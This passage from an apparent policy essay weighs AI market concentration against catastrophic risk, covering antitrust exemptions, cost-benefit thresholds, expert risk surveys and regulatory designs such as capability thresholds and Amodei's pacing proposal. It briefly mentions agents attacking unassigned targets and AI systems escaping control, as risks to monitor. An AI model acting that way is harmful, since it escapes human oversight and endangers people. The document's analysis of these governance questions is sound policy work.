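| Agency guidance | The companies | None |
| Amended research statute | The companies, under outside review | Rule of reason, and possibly no trebling |
| Banks–Schiff bill | The companies, after notifying the Justice Department | A defence they have to prove |
| Broad exemption | The companies | Complete, within its scope |
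| Law requiring a pause | Congress | Little need for any |

Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, oppose any antitrust exemption. They call the companies' request "a ruse" and propose a structure for safety talks until Washington provides real leadership. The companies' own conduct gives this view some support. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025 without an exemption, although only on models that were already public. Miller, a practising lawyer, also finds in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law leaves more room for collective safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests.

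An exemption would also be hard to confine to safety. Companies that are allowed to discuss when to release their models will learn one another's plans, and they can use them when setting prices or deciding which customers to pursue. If customers cannot sue, they lose their main protection against this. The companies would also have less reason to ask Congress for binding rules, because they could control the pace of releases themselves.

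Not every request for legal protection is a ruse, though. Agreeing to stop work on an unreleased model is very different from testing a public one together, and the law on such an agreement is unclear enough to deter an honest company. Felstead rejects a general exemption for much the same reasons as its opponents but still wants a narrow protection for safety agreements. Congress has not settled the matter. In September, Gold's *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (2026) reported on an attempt to attach an exemption to the annual defence bill. In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce was still asking contributors to its *AI & Antitrust* (2026) whether a joint slowdown is ordinary safety cooperation or needs special protection.

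### A law that orders the pause

If a statute required every frontier developer to stop at a specified level of danger, most of the antitrust problem would disappear, because companies that obey the same law are not conspiring. Inspections and penalties would be ordinary enforcement instead of evidence against the companies. The law would also bind developers that would never have signed an agreement. Felstead calls such a statute the cleanest solution but the least likely in the near term.

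A mandate does not remove the risk of capture, since companies may lobby together over every detail. It would matter a great deal to competition whether the law limited capabilities or the speed of progress. If it set a ceiling on dangerous capabilities, smaller developers would catch up while the leaders waited there, and the leaders' rents would shrink. If it limited how fast each company could advance, followers could not close the gap while the limit lasted. Both rules would slow the frontier, but a leading company would have good commercial reasons to prefer the speed limit.

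## Weighing monopoly losses against catastrophe

A limit on the speed of AI development could be worth having if it made a catastrophe much less likely, even if it also protected the leading firms' monopoly profits. Deciding this means comparing lost income with lost lives. Governments already do this for road safety and pollution, using estimates of what people will pay to avoid a small risk of death.

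### The break-even point

Suppose that keeping frontier development in a few hands costs everyone a share s of their yearly consumption, and lowers the probability of a catastrophe that kills everyone by Δp. Let v be the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. In each future year people give up s, but they are more likely by Δp to be alive, which is worth Δp × v. Concentration is then worth accepting, roughly, if

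Δp × v > s.

The economist Charles Jones puts v at about 6 in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023; journal version 2024). A common American figure for the value of a life is $10 million. For a 40-year-old with 40 years left, that is $250,000 a year, about six times average consumption of $40,000 a year. If s is 3%, the threshold is 3% ÷ 6, or half a percentage point.

Both inputs are illustrative. Jones uses a consumption figure of $56,000 in a later paper, which would make v about 4.5 and raise the threshold to 0.67 percentage points. In the United States, 3% of consumption is about $560 billion a year, roughly eight times Anthropic's annualised revenue in the third quarter of 2026, so the example describes a much larger AI industry than today's. The value of s should include only lost output. In the earlier example of a model priced at $25, lost output was half the sum transferred to the developer.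 At the same ratio, an s of 3% would imply transfers of 6% of consumption.

The formula assumes that the people who bear the monopoly's losses will live under it for the rest of their lives. If the monopoly lasted ten years and a catastrophe would take 40 years of life from people, the threshold would fall to a quarter of its value, or 0.125 points. Fast following would shorten the monopoly, but it would also shorten the period of containment and so reduce Δp.

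The formula also works only for small changes in risk. In Gan's main example of a race, going from three laboratories to two lowers the probability of catastrophe by 22 percentage points. Multiplying that by 6 gives 132% of consumption, but people cannot give up more than 100%.

### If concentration raises the risk

Most of the argument about monopoly concerns s, the share of consumption people lose to it, but whether concentration raises or lowers the probability of catastrophe (the sign of Δp) matters more. If concentration raises that probability by half a percentage point, people lose 3% of their consumption and bear added risk equivalent to losing another 3%. They would then be worse off under a monopoly even if s were zero.

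Concentration could raise the risk of catastrophe by speeding up development, exposing every user to the same flaw or helping a small group seize power. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that consolidation improves welfare only in some environments.

Suppose an official thinks there is a 60% chance that concentration lowers the risk by two points and a 40% chance that it raises the risk by two points. The expected reduction is 0.4 points, just short of the threshold. At 65% and 35% it is 0.6 points, and the official should accept concentration. A small change in confidence about the direction of the effect therefore reverses the decision. Halving s would lower the threshold by only a quarter of a point, while being wrong about the direction changes Δp by four points.

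### Costs and benefits outside the formula

The formula counts only people now alive. Adding future generations makes no difference if the monopoly is permanent, because they would bear its losses as well as benefit from the lower risk. If the monopoly is temporary, they gain the chance to exist and lose little, so the threshold falls. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, adds as many future people as are alive today and values each of their lives at twice the remaining life of an average American. That triples the value of preventing extinction, and would cut the threshold for a temporary monopoly to a third of its original level.

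Concentration may also delay benefits that s does not measure, especially in medicine. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom points out that 170,000 people die every day, which is about 62 million a year, or 0.75% of the world's population. If a year's delay held back a technology that would have prevented all those deaths, the delay would have to lower the probability of extinction by about 0.75 percentage points just to save as many lives as were lost. Few people expect AI to end death in a single year, but if it could prevent even a tenth of those deaths, the harm from delay would still be noticeably greater.

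The formula also leaves out who receives the rents. It counts a dollar that moves from a customer to a shareholder as no loss. If the customer is a clinic in a poor country and the shareholder is already rich, most people would count some of the transfer as a loss.

The formula handles political power least well, because the harm done by a developer or government that could no longer be removed can't be expressed as a share of consumption. A permanent dictatorship would be an existential catastrophe under the usual definition, so its probability belongs in Δp, where it counts against concentration.

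Finally, the formula compares concentration only with doing nothing, but another policy might reduce the risk with smaller losses. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) simulates a rule that makes a laboratory do safety research before it resumes development, while the number of laboratories stays the same. Under cautious assumptions about how productive that research is, the risk of catastrophe is 8% with the rule, compared with 75% at full speed. Customers lose 13% of the value of AI services over five years, including all of the value in the first two years. If safety research is as productive as Gan's main scenario assumes, the loss is only 4.1% under the version of the rule that affects customers least.

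Gan does not convert the two harms into one figure, but the formula can. If AI services made up a tenth of consumption, losing 13% of them would reduce consumption by 1.3%, and the threshold would be about 0.2 points. The rule's effect would still exceed this threshold even if it were only a hundredth of the 67 points in the simulation. Because the 75% is only an assumption, the example shows the size of the margin but does not measure the danger.

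### How much risk growth could justify

Jones asks a broader question about how much extinction risk a society should accept for the benefits of AI. In the simplest version, AI raises consumption by g = 10% a year and carries a yearly extinction risk δ. The society should continue as long as δ × v ≤ g. If v is 6, a 1% yearly risk makes δ × v equal to 6%, so the society should go ahead, but a 2% risk raises it to 12%, so the society should stop at once.

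A society that goes ahead gets richer, so its members have more to lose by dying. This raises v, and the society should stop when v reaches 10. How soon that happens depends on the curvature of utility, γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. When consumption doubles, the value of one more dollar falls to half of what it was if γ is 1, a quarter if γ is 2 and an eighth if γ is 3.

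With γ at 1, v reaches 10 only when consumption has grown 55-fold. That takes 40 years at 10% growth, by which time the accumulated risk of extinction is about one in three. With γ at 2, the society should stop after 4.5 years, when consumption is 57% higher and the accumulated risk is 4%. With γ at 3, it should accept an accumulated risk of only 2%.

In a second version, the society decides once whether to adopt AI and runs the whole risk at that moment. Jones calculates the largest risk worth taking, assuming consumption would otherwise grow at 2% a year. In some cases AI also halves the death rate, which raises life expectancy from 100 to 200 years.

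| What AI brings if it goes well | γ = 1.01 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% growth | 35% | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| 10% growth and half the death rate | 57% | 29% | 26.5% |
| Unlimited consumption at once | 93% | 7.1% | 2.6% |
| Unlimited consumption and half the death rate | 95% | 30% | 27% |

When γ is 2 or 3, even unlimited wealth justifies little risk. With γ at 2, a year at today's average American consumption is worth 6 units of utility, and a year of unlimited consumption is worth 7. The benefit of longer life has no such limit because it comes from additional years of life, which are also what people lose in an extinction.

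If γ is 2 or more, high prices for AI do limited harm to people who are already well off, but a monopoly that slowed the search for medical treatments could harm them a great deal. For a poorer person who consumes half as much as the average American, v is only 2.5 when γ is 2, so a 3% loss would be worth accepting only if it reduced the risk by at least 1.2 percentage points.

Bostrom goes much further than Jones. If superintelligence would raise average remaining life from 40 years to 1,400, launching it would lengthen life on average as long as the risk of killing everyone was below about 97%. By the same calculation, a gain of 20 years would justify a risk of up to 33%. But few people would accept a 97% chance of dying now for a 3% chance of an enormously long life, even if their expected lifespan stayed the same. The calculation also compares launching now with never launching. When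 Bostrom assumes that safety improves with time, the best choice is often to wait, though usually for less than ten years.

Jones also notes that it may be best to delay until the risk cannot fall any further. Houlden's extension of the paper adds growth without AI and the option to pause, and both additions weaken the case for accepting a high risk. The large numbers in the table are therefore limits only for a society that has no safer way to get the same benefits.

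### Learning before adopting

A society can also adopt a new technology in some industries before others. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model an economy whose industries can switch to a technology that grows faster than the old one but may prove harmful. In their example, the technology has a 20% chance of proving harmful, and the harm would take 20 years on average to appear. Damage would range from one to five times an industry's output, and half the industries that had switched could not switch back.

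On these figures, the probability that a disaster will ever come falls from 20% to about 8% after 20 years without one. The best policy is to adopt the technology first in the industries where harm would be smallest, then in others as confidence grows. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the technology grows at 2.6% a year, and almost 60 if it grows at 3.8%.

In this model, a more capable technology should spread more slowly because it also does more damage. When most of its benefits lie far ahead, a short delay gives up little of their total value. The result holds only where the possible damage exceeds the benefits. Where the damage is small, faster growth is a reason to adopt sooner.

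Private firms adopt AI too early because they count only the damage they would suffer. Industries may also adopt it in the wrong order. A social media company, for example, could profit from AI-written disinformation even if it were disastrous for democracy. Acemoglu and Lensman show that a separate tax on AI use in each industry could correct both mistakes. A simpler rule would let low-risk industries choose when to adopt and make high-risk ones wait.

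A monopoly is a poor substitute for either policy. Its high price would slow adoption, but by excluding customers who could not pay rather than those whose use was dangerous. A small school might go without AI while a rich company with a risky project bought all it wanted.

Acemoglu and Lensman assume that society learns at the same speed no matter how many industries use the technology. They acknowledge that early use might teach people how to use it safely, which would favour experiments in a few industries. Their timetable also depends on someone being able to hold back adoption for decades, which is impossible with open-weight models.

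### Estimates from 0.38% to 25%

All these calculations depend on the probability of catastrophe, and expert estimates of it differ enormously. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which AI experts and "superforecasters", people with unusually good forecasting records, spent months trying to persuade one another, but few changed their minds. AI Impacts' *FAQ* gives the results of a 2023 survey of thousands of AI researchers. In February 2026, 59 leaders and thinkers in AI safety and existential risk answered similar questions.

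The last column of the table shows how much of the danger concentration would have to remove to reach the half-point threshold.

| Group | Median probability | Share of the risk to remove |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022: extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | More than all of it |
| AI experts, 2022: extinction by 2100 | 3% | 17% |
| AI researchers, 2023: extinction or something similar | 5% (10% on one wording) | 10% (5%) |
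| AI safety and existential-risk leaders, 2026: extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100 | 25% | 2% |

People within each group also disagree. A quarter of the AI experts in the tournament said 0.25% or less, and a quarter said 12% or more. The questions also differ, and the two from 2022 and 2023 predate most of the abilities that now worry governments. People who already fear AI are more likely to work on its safety, and perhaps to answer surveys about it. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports critics' complaint that this speculation distracts from harms AI already causes, such as discrimination and loss of privacy.

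### Acting on numbers nobody can check

*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) argues that governments should not use these estimates at all. Insurers can predict car accidents from past accidents, and astronomers can estimate the danger from large asteroids using physics and records of small impacts. Nobody has comparable data or theory for extinction by AI, so forecasters are guessing.

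A good record on other questions also does little to show that a forecaster's estimates of rare dangers are accurate. If one forecaster always gave the true probability and another did the same but never went below 1%, it would take something like 100 million forecasts under a common scoring rule to show reliably that the first was better. A forecaster could therefore exaggerate rare dangers for a whole career without it showing in their scores.

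This is a good reason to distrust any precise figure, but a government must still decide. If it rejects a policy that costs 3% of consumption, it is in effect judging that the policy would reduce the risk by less than half a percentage point, or that the policy's other costs are too high. Narayanan and Kapoor make such a judgement when they write that restricting AI development is likely to increase existential risk. Their claim about the sign of Δp rests on no better data than the forecasts they criticise.

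Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about legitimacy is harder to answer. They hold that a state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of beliefs that reasonable people can reject, especially when the limits burden some people much more than others. A ban on open-weight models would take something valuable from identifiable companies and researchers because of a danger many experts consider remote. They prefer policies that would help even if the risk were negligible. That is a sensible place to start, but it would rule out some precautions that are worthwhile only if the risk is high.

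They also warn against a version of Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of infinite reward should outweigh everything else. If extinction would prevent a trillion future lives, a policy that lowered its probability by one in a billion would save a thousand lives on average, and almost any sacrifice could seem justified. Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley agree that this reasoning is too demanding for a democratic government to follow. They argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports spending much more on preventing catastrophes.

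Counting only people now alive limits the estimated value of reducing the risk. With v at 6, lowering the risk by one in a million is worth 0.0006% of consumption, or about 34 cents a year for an average American. Jones (2025) also finds that the best level of spending on AI safety averaged 8.1% of GDP across 10 million simulations with different assumptions. It was zero in a third of them, where the risk was very low or spending did little to reduce it.

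Another objection is that nobody can observe a prevented catastrophe, whereas rents show up in the prices and profits in company accounts every quarter. If a government gives up competition and no disaster follows, its officials can say the policy worked, and nobody can prove them wrong. A protected company would have an incentive to support that claim. But waiting for proof is also a problem, because the only conclusive evidence of the danger would be the catastrophe itself.

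Smaller failures can provide some evidence before any catastrophe happens. Inspectors can count stolen weights, failed safety tests and agents that attack targets nobody gave them. If a few supervised developers had as many of these incidents in total as the competing developers had before, there would be little reason to think that reducing the number of developers had made anyone safer.

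## Policies that try to limit both dangers

A government worried about both monopoly and catastrophe can act without first deciding how many developers there should be. It can control the leading developers' prices, break up their suppliers, supervise only the most dangerous models, slow every developer at once, or build AI through a public project.

### Regulating the leaders like utilities

Vipra and Korinek propose that regulators keep the market contestable by stopping the leading developers from using predatory pricing, lobbying or control of suppliers and customers to keep newcomers out. Regulators would also treat those developers much as governments treat electricity companies. Customers would have a right to reasonable prices and equal access, and developers would have to disclose information and meet standards for safety, privacy and reliability. The rules for human professionals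 would also cover AI, so a system that gave financial advice would face regulation similar to a human adviser's.

A utility regulator usually adds up the cost of serving customers, including a fair return on investment, and sets a price that covers it. Take the earlier example of a model that costs $10 per unit to run. Customers buy 100 million units at $10 and 50 million at $25, and demand falls evenly in between. Suppose training cost $480 million. A monopolist charges $25 and keeps $270 million after paying for training. A regulator could set the price at $16. Customers would then buy 80 million units, and the $6 margin would exactly pay for training. The loss that arises because customers buy fewer units than they would at $10 would fall from $375 million to $60 million.

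Goldstein and Salib object that price regulation would damage innovation because some training runs fail, which the example leaves out. If one run in three earns nothing, a developer needs to earn $720 million above running costs from each success to break even. An unregulated monopolist earns $750 million, so the investment is worthwhile. At a price of $16 it earns only $480 million, and no sensible company would train the model. To allow for the failures, a regulator would have to set the price at $22, just $3 below the monopoly price.

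The regulator would also have to judge which research was necessary, and OpenAI alone spent $19 billion on research and development in 2025. The economists Harvey Averch and Leland Johnson showed in 1962 that a company guaranteed a return on whatever it invests has reason to invest too much. Where an electricity company might build a power station nobody needs, an AI developer might build bigger data centres and train bigger models, which would worsen the danger that advocates of control fear most.

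However, limiting the winner's profits could slow the race. In Gan's formula, three laboratories would accept a month's delay only if it cut the hazard by at least 8.3%. If the prize for winning made up half as large a share of their potential earnings, a 4.5% cut would be enough.

As Vipra and Korinek describe them, the duties mainly concern what customers receive, so they would do little about a dangerous model that a company uses only internally. They could also take effect too late. American regulators often take most of a year to settle an electricity price, and by then followers may have matched the leader's model.

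### Separating the layers and adding a public option

The ownership and technology of chips and data centres change more slowly than those of the best model. Narechania and Sitaraman (2024), in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, divide the industry into four layers (chips, cloud computing, models and applications) and argue that its basic structure is stable enough to regulate now. They expect rules set in advance to work better than antitrust cases brought afterwards, because companies use the delay to entrench themselves in the market and in politics. In an earlier paper, *Antimonopoly Tools for Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Sitaraman and Narechania, 2023), they complained that the debate over regulating AI had largely ignored market structure.

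The strongest tool is structural separation, which forbids a company that controls one layer of the AI industry from owning a business in another. In 1906 Congress applied this idea to railways by barring them from carrying most goods they had produced themselves. Google designs chips, rents out data centres, develops models and sells applications, so a full separation would break it up. A non-discrimination duty is milder. It would let Google keep all four businesses but require it to rent computing power to Anthropic on the same terms as to its own model developers. Interoperability rules would make it easier for customers to change suppliers.

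These tools deal well with favouritism and refusals to supply, but separation does not create a second supplier. Nvidia already earns most of its money from chips, so a law that kept it out of other layers of the industry would hardly affect its prices.

A government could create a public option by running its own AI service alongside private ones and selling at cost, which would limit what the others could charge. California's SB 53 set up a group to plan a public computing cloud, CalCompute, for researchers and others. Running a public service at the frontier would be extremely expensive, since Anthropic alone spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in one quarter of 2026. A public cloud is more likely to help universities and start-ups work a little behind the frontier, where they add less to the race.

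Separating cloud providers from AI laboratories would have mixed effects on catastrophic risk. A cloud provider that owned no models could report a suspicious training run without harming a laboratory of its own. But a laboratory separated from a rich parent company would depend more on investors and quick revenue, and might cut testing to secure them. Narechania and Sitaraman are concerned about national security mainly because production that depends on a single company or place can fail all at once.

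A duty to serve everyone equally also conflicts with staged access. Anthropic could not have chosen about 50 organisations for Mythos Preview if the law had required it to treat all customers alike. Railways had a duty to serve the public but could refuse dangerous goods, and an AI law could include a similar exception. An outside body would have to review refusals, or developers would use the exception against competitors.

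Sitaraman returned to the argument in *Antimonopoly and Artificial Intelligence*, after DeepSeek released its cheaply trained model. DeepSeek's success weakens the claim that a stable oligopoly controls models. It weakens the argument about chips and cloud computing much less, because DeepSeek also used Nvidia's chips. For the same reason, Narechania and Sitaraman consider open models an imperfect substitute for other competition.

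### A supervised frontier and a free market below it

Governments could also strictly supervise only those models that reach a set level of skill at, say, hacking or designing pathogens. Developers of these models would have to keep the weights private, admit evaluators and vet customers. Anyone could train, sell or publish a model below that level without permission. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) also uses a capability threshold, defining pacing as moderating when AI systems above a specified capability level are developed.

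These policies become harder to apply as old capabilities become cheap. If the compute needed for a given ability halves every eight months, an ability that takes 10^26 operations today will take about 1.6 × 10^24 in four years. Regulators would have to lower a threshold measured in operations to that level to keep covering the same ability. A threshold measured in ability could stay where it was, but the cost of reaching it would fall from, say, $1 billion to $16 million, which hundreds of organisations could afford.

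The regulator must then either supervise all of them or raise the threshold, leaving the old ability to the free market. Raising it makes sense once defences have made the ability much less harmful, or once so many people have the ability that the rule restrains only law-abiding people. Hacking ability quickly became that widespread in 2026. If the threshold had been set at the level of Mythos 5 in June, anyone could have downloaded a model about as good by November, and supervising American developers at that level would no longer have hindered criminals.

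The threshold for pathogens should not rise simply because time has passed, since defences against them take far longer to build. Each danger therefore needs its own threshold. If an ability is cheap to develop and still very dangerous, supervising developers can't contain it, so governments have to control something else, such as orders for synthetic DNA.

This design limits rents effectively below the threshold but poorly above it. Suppose a follower is six months behind the leaders, and the regulator reviews its thresholds once a year. Unless the follower accepts supervision, it must wait another six months on average after catching up before it can sell freely, which doubles the leaders' protected period. The leaders would therefore have good reason to lobby for keeping the threshold low. Lawmakers could make each restriction expire after a fixed time unless the regulator produced evidence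 for renewing it.

Developers might also train models to stay just below the threshold. That would be welcome if they did it by removing dangerous skills, as Moonshot tried to do with Kimi K3.1 Pro. But a model can cross the threshold after release if someone finds a better way to use it. VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates have long warned about small models that users can download and customise, and this design leaves most of those models unrestricted.

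### A common pace set by law

Amodei's outline of November 2026 would control training and research as well as releases. Developers would have to disclose serious incidents and assess the risks whenever they began training a frontier model or using one internally. Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test the models. If the risk to the public was unacceptable, the government could block a release, a training run or internal use, under a defined procedure meant to prevent secret or arbitrary decisions. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, calls this system close to a licence to train.

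The rule on internal use fills a gap. VandeHei and Allen relay a report that many OpenAI and Anthropic employees think their companies' most powerful internal models can no longer be released safely.

Amodei would add a waiting period, because a withheld model can still help to build its successor. For perhaps 60 to 90 days, a developer could not use a significantly more capable model to improve the capabilities of later frontier models, and an agency could extend the wait considerably. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates the effect of the waiting period if it started in January 2027 and applied to every small improvement.

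| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days (Anthropic's own experiment) | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days (Amodei's proposal) | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

These figures are medians of very wide ranges. Lifland supports the waiting period but wants a longer one. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, much longer than America's lead over China, so an international agreement is probably necessary. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible and then negotiate. Amodei considers a general pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Lifland and colleagues reply that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese companies, which would have weaker models to distil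 and less to steal.

Critics also disagree with Amodei about what to limit. In September Amodei had considered capping the compute that companies use for capability research, but by November preferred to block models whose safeguards had not kept up with their capabilities. According to Parekh, this was because blocking such models rewards companies for making them safer. But officials would have to judge whether the safeguards were good enough, which is harder than auditing the share of compute a company uses for capability research. Lifland thinks such judgements will inevitably be contested while the science of risk assessment is so immature.

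*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes such a cap. Companies would regularly disclose how they use their compute, and an independent auditor would check the disclosures. Larsen and Dean estimate that capping capability research at 15% of compute from January 2027 would delay a rapid, self-reinforcing rise in AI capabilities by about a year. Similarly, cutting that share from 50% to 11% adds ten months in Gan's simulation. The two results are not independent, though, because Gan took the starting figures from the AI Futures Project, which published Larsen and Dean's proposal.

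A cap might also lower prices, which Amodei's outline does not try to do. In Larsen and Dean's example, a company uses 64% of its compute for capability research and 19% for serving customers. When it shifts compute to meet a cap of about 20%, the share for serving customers rises to 51%. The company could then answer more than two and a half times as many requests with the same chips, and would probably have to charge less to sell the extra capacity. Few other proposals for reducing catastrophic risk would benefit competition so directly.

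The waiting period could also help followers. A company using older models for its research would not have to wait, while the leader could not immediately use its best model to extend its lead. By Raschka's measure, open-weight models were 93 days behind in early December, about as long as the longest wait Amodei proposes. If the wait began when training ended, which may be long before the public release, the leader's advantage would shrink by less than this comparison implies.

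Other parts of the plan could strengthen the leading companies. Amodei wants federal law to be mainly a minimum that states can exceed, and does not want compliance to protect companies from lawsuits. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, strongly agrees on both points. The courts and the states could then still act if a federal regulator became too close to the industry. But complying with many different state laws costs more, and small developers can least afford it unless each state exempts them.

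*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that Amodei's appeal met a chilly reception outside Anthropic. *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* (Allyn, 2026) reports critics' warning that a slowdown could consolidate the leading laboratories' power just as many others are trying to catch up. Karpf points out that Anthropic has been advertising a potential market of $30 trillion while asking for slower progress. Mowshowitz, who wants more caution, objects to Amodei's claim that Anthropic can improve other companies' practices by leading the field, because its lead also makes those companies hurry.

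OpenAI's alternative would limit how far AI may surpass people and raise the limit as companies prove that their safeguards work. Parekh notes that the proposal includes no government role, waiting period or means of enforcement. Amodei's version is more likely to bind a reluctant company. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027 and are preparing AI legislation in the Senate, but any bill will need President Trump's signature.

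### One public project

A government could end the race among its own companies by merging them. *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, calls the overall effect of such a merger very unclear. It tentatively concludes that a single project would probably do more harm than good because it would concentrate so much power.

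Forethought expects a single project to reduce racing between Western developers, but perhaps not by much, because regulation could also restrain several companies, and teams within one project might still compete. Companies also have some reason to expose one another's mistakes, and a single project would lose this scrutiny. The effect on the race with China could go either way. Pooling compute might give the United States a bigger lead and more time to be careful, or China might respond by merging its own developers and speeding up.

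Forethought also thinks a single project's weights would be harder to steal, but it is unsure whether theft would become less likely, because foreign spies would try harder to get them.

If one project were the only seller of advanced AI, it could charge very high prices or keep the best systems for itself. Forethought suggests letting many companies adapt the project's models and compete to sell access to them. The law could also restrict the project's right to make money, buy advertising, invest in media companies or lobby. These legal limits are weaker than competition because a government can repeal them, whereas a company with rivals has to keep selling good products to survive.

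Profit sharing changes who receives a monopolist's rents, while public ownership also makes it possible to supply more. In the utility example, the monopolist charged $25 and kept $270 million after paying for training. A government that took half of this would collect $135 million for the public, but the most profitable price would still be $25, and customers would still go without 50 million useful units. A public owner could lower the price to $16 and supply more of those units.

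Sharing profits could also weaken the race if the rules target the winner's gains. A tax that takes the same proportion of every laboratory's income does not change the relative advantage of winning, so in Gan's formula it has no effect on speed. Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed a "windfall clause" in 2020, under which a company would promise to give away part of any extraordinarily large profits. This would reduce the prize for winning, but a company may later drop its promise. In 2019 OpenAI limited its first investors' returns to 100 times their money, and it removed the limit when it restructured in 2025.

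Several countries could own an AI project together. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) examines how desirable a joint government project to develop AGI would be and what the best feasible version would look like, though its contributors describe most of the series as unfinished work that they do not plan to continue. Intelsat, a satellite organisation founded in 1964, is a precedent for shared ownership. Its members contributed capital, earned a return on it and eventually held shares in proportion to their use of the satellites. Countries that share an AI project's profits have less reason to start a rival project, but they would also have to agree on who could use the model, which is a much more sensitive matter than sharing satellites for telephone calls.

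*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, includes a proposal for a looser arrangement. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe suggest an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies. They think ordinary arms control would fail because civilian and military AI are so alike that inspectors would have to examine military and commercial secrets. The cartel would instead make military systems recognisable by requiring distinct hardware, watermarks or special safety protocols. Its members would go on developing AI separately.

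Vaynman and Volpe expect companies to join for higher prices from governments, continued access to lucrative markets and public help with compliance costs. The cartel would therefore reward cooperation with profits above competitive levels, and it might exclude newcomers from government contracts. It could make a war caused by misjudging a rival's weapons less likely, but it would do little about a criminal with an open-weight model or a civilian system that escapes control.

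### What competition authorities are doing

Competition authorities already have some of the powers that these designs need, and have used them mainly on the large technology companies connected to the model developers. In September 2025 an American judge ordered Google to share some search data with qualified rivals and banned exclusive contracts for its search engine and its Gemini app. The Justice Department had earlier dropped a demand that Google sell its stakes in AI companies, including Anthropic. In 2026 the American agencies also had to deal with the laboratories' request for an antitrust exemption.

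The European Commission has moved closer to imposing non-discrimination duties. In November 2025 it began examining whether Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services should come under the strictest duties of the Digital Markets Act, the EU's law on powerful digital platforms, and aimed to finish in about a year. The following month it opened an investigation into whether Meta was shutting rival AI assistants out of WhatsApp.

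In July 2025 a panel of Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) recommended that the authority investigate Amazon and Microsoft under new powers over digital markets. That October the CMA brought Google's search business under those powers, including its AI-generated answers but not its Gemini assistant.

No authority in these cases weighed whether a remedy would make a catastrophe more likely. When the CMA reviewed foundation models in 2023, it deliberately left safety to other parts of government. In July 2024 the American, European and British authorities issued a joint statement on AI that listed three threats to competition: control of scarce inputs, large companies extending their power into AI, and partnerships that steer the market. The statement did not discuss the danger of spreading a capable model more widely.

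This division of labour is reasonable when a remedy concerns search data or messaging apps, but it would be risky if a competition authority ordered a frontier developer to give rivals its model. American reactor licensing once required one agency to consider both safety and competition, but governments could avoid the worst mistakes without merging their agencies. A competition authority could ask its country's AI testing institute for an opinion before ordering a developer to share its model, and a safety regulator could consult the competition authority before setting a threshold.

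### The five designs compared

| Design | Effect on rents | Effect on catastrophic risk | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility regulation | Lower prices, if the regulator judges costs well | Safety standards for services; a smaller prize for winning | Followers may catch up before the regulator sets a price |
| Separation, equal access and a public option | Less favouritism; a new supplier if the public option is big enough | Mixed; equal access can conflict with vetting customers | Frontier computing is very expensive |
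| Capability threshold | Free competition below the line; temporary rents above it | Strict control of the newest dangerous abilities | Abilities can become cheap before defences are ready |
| Common pace set by law | Little direct effect, though a compute cap could lower prices | A slower race, by months under Amodei's wait | It binds one country and relies on contested judgements |
| Single public project | Public control of prices and profits | No domestic race; uncertain effect on the foreign one | Extreme concentration of power |
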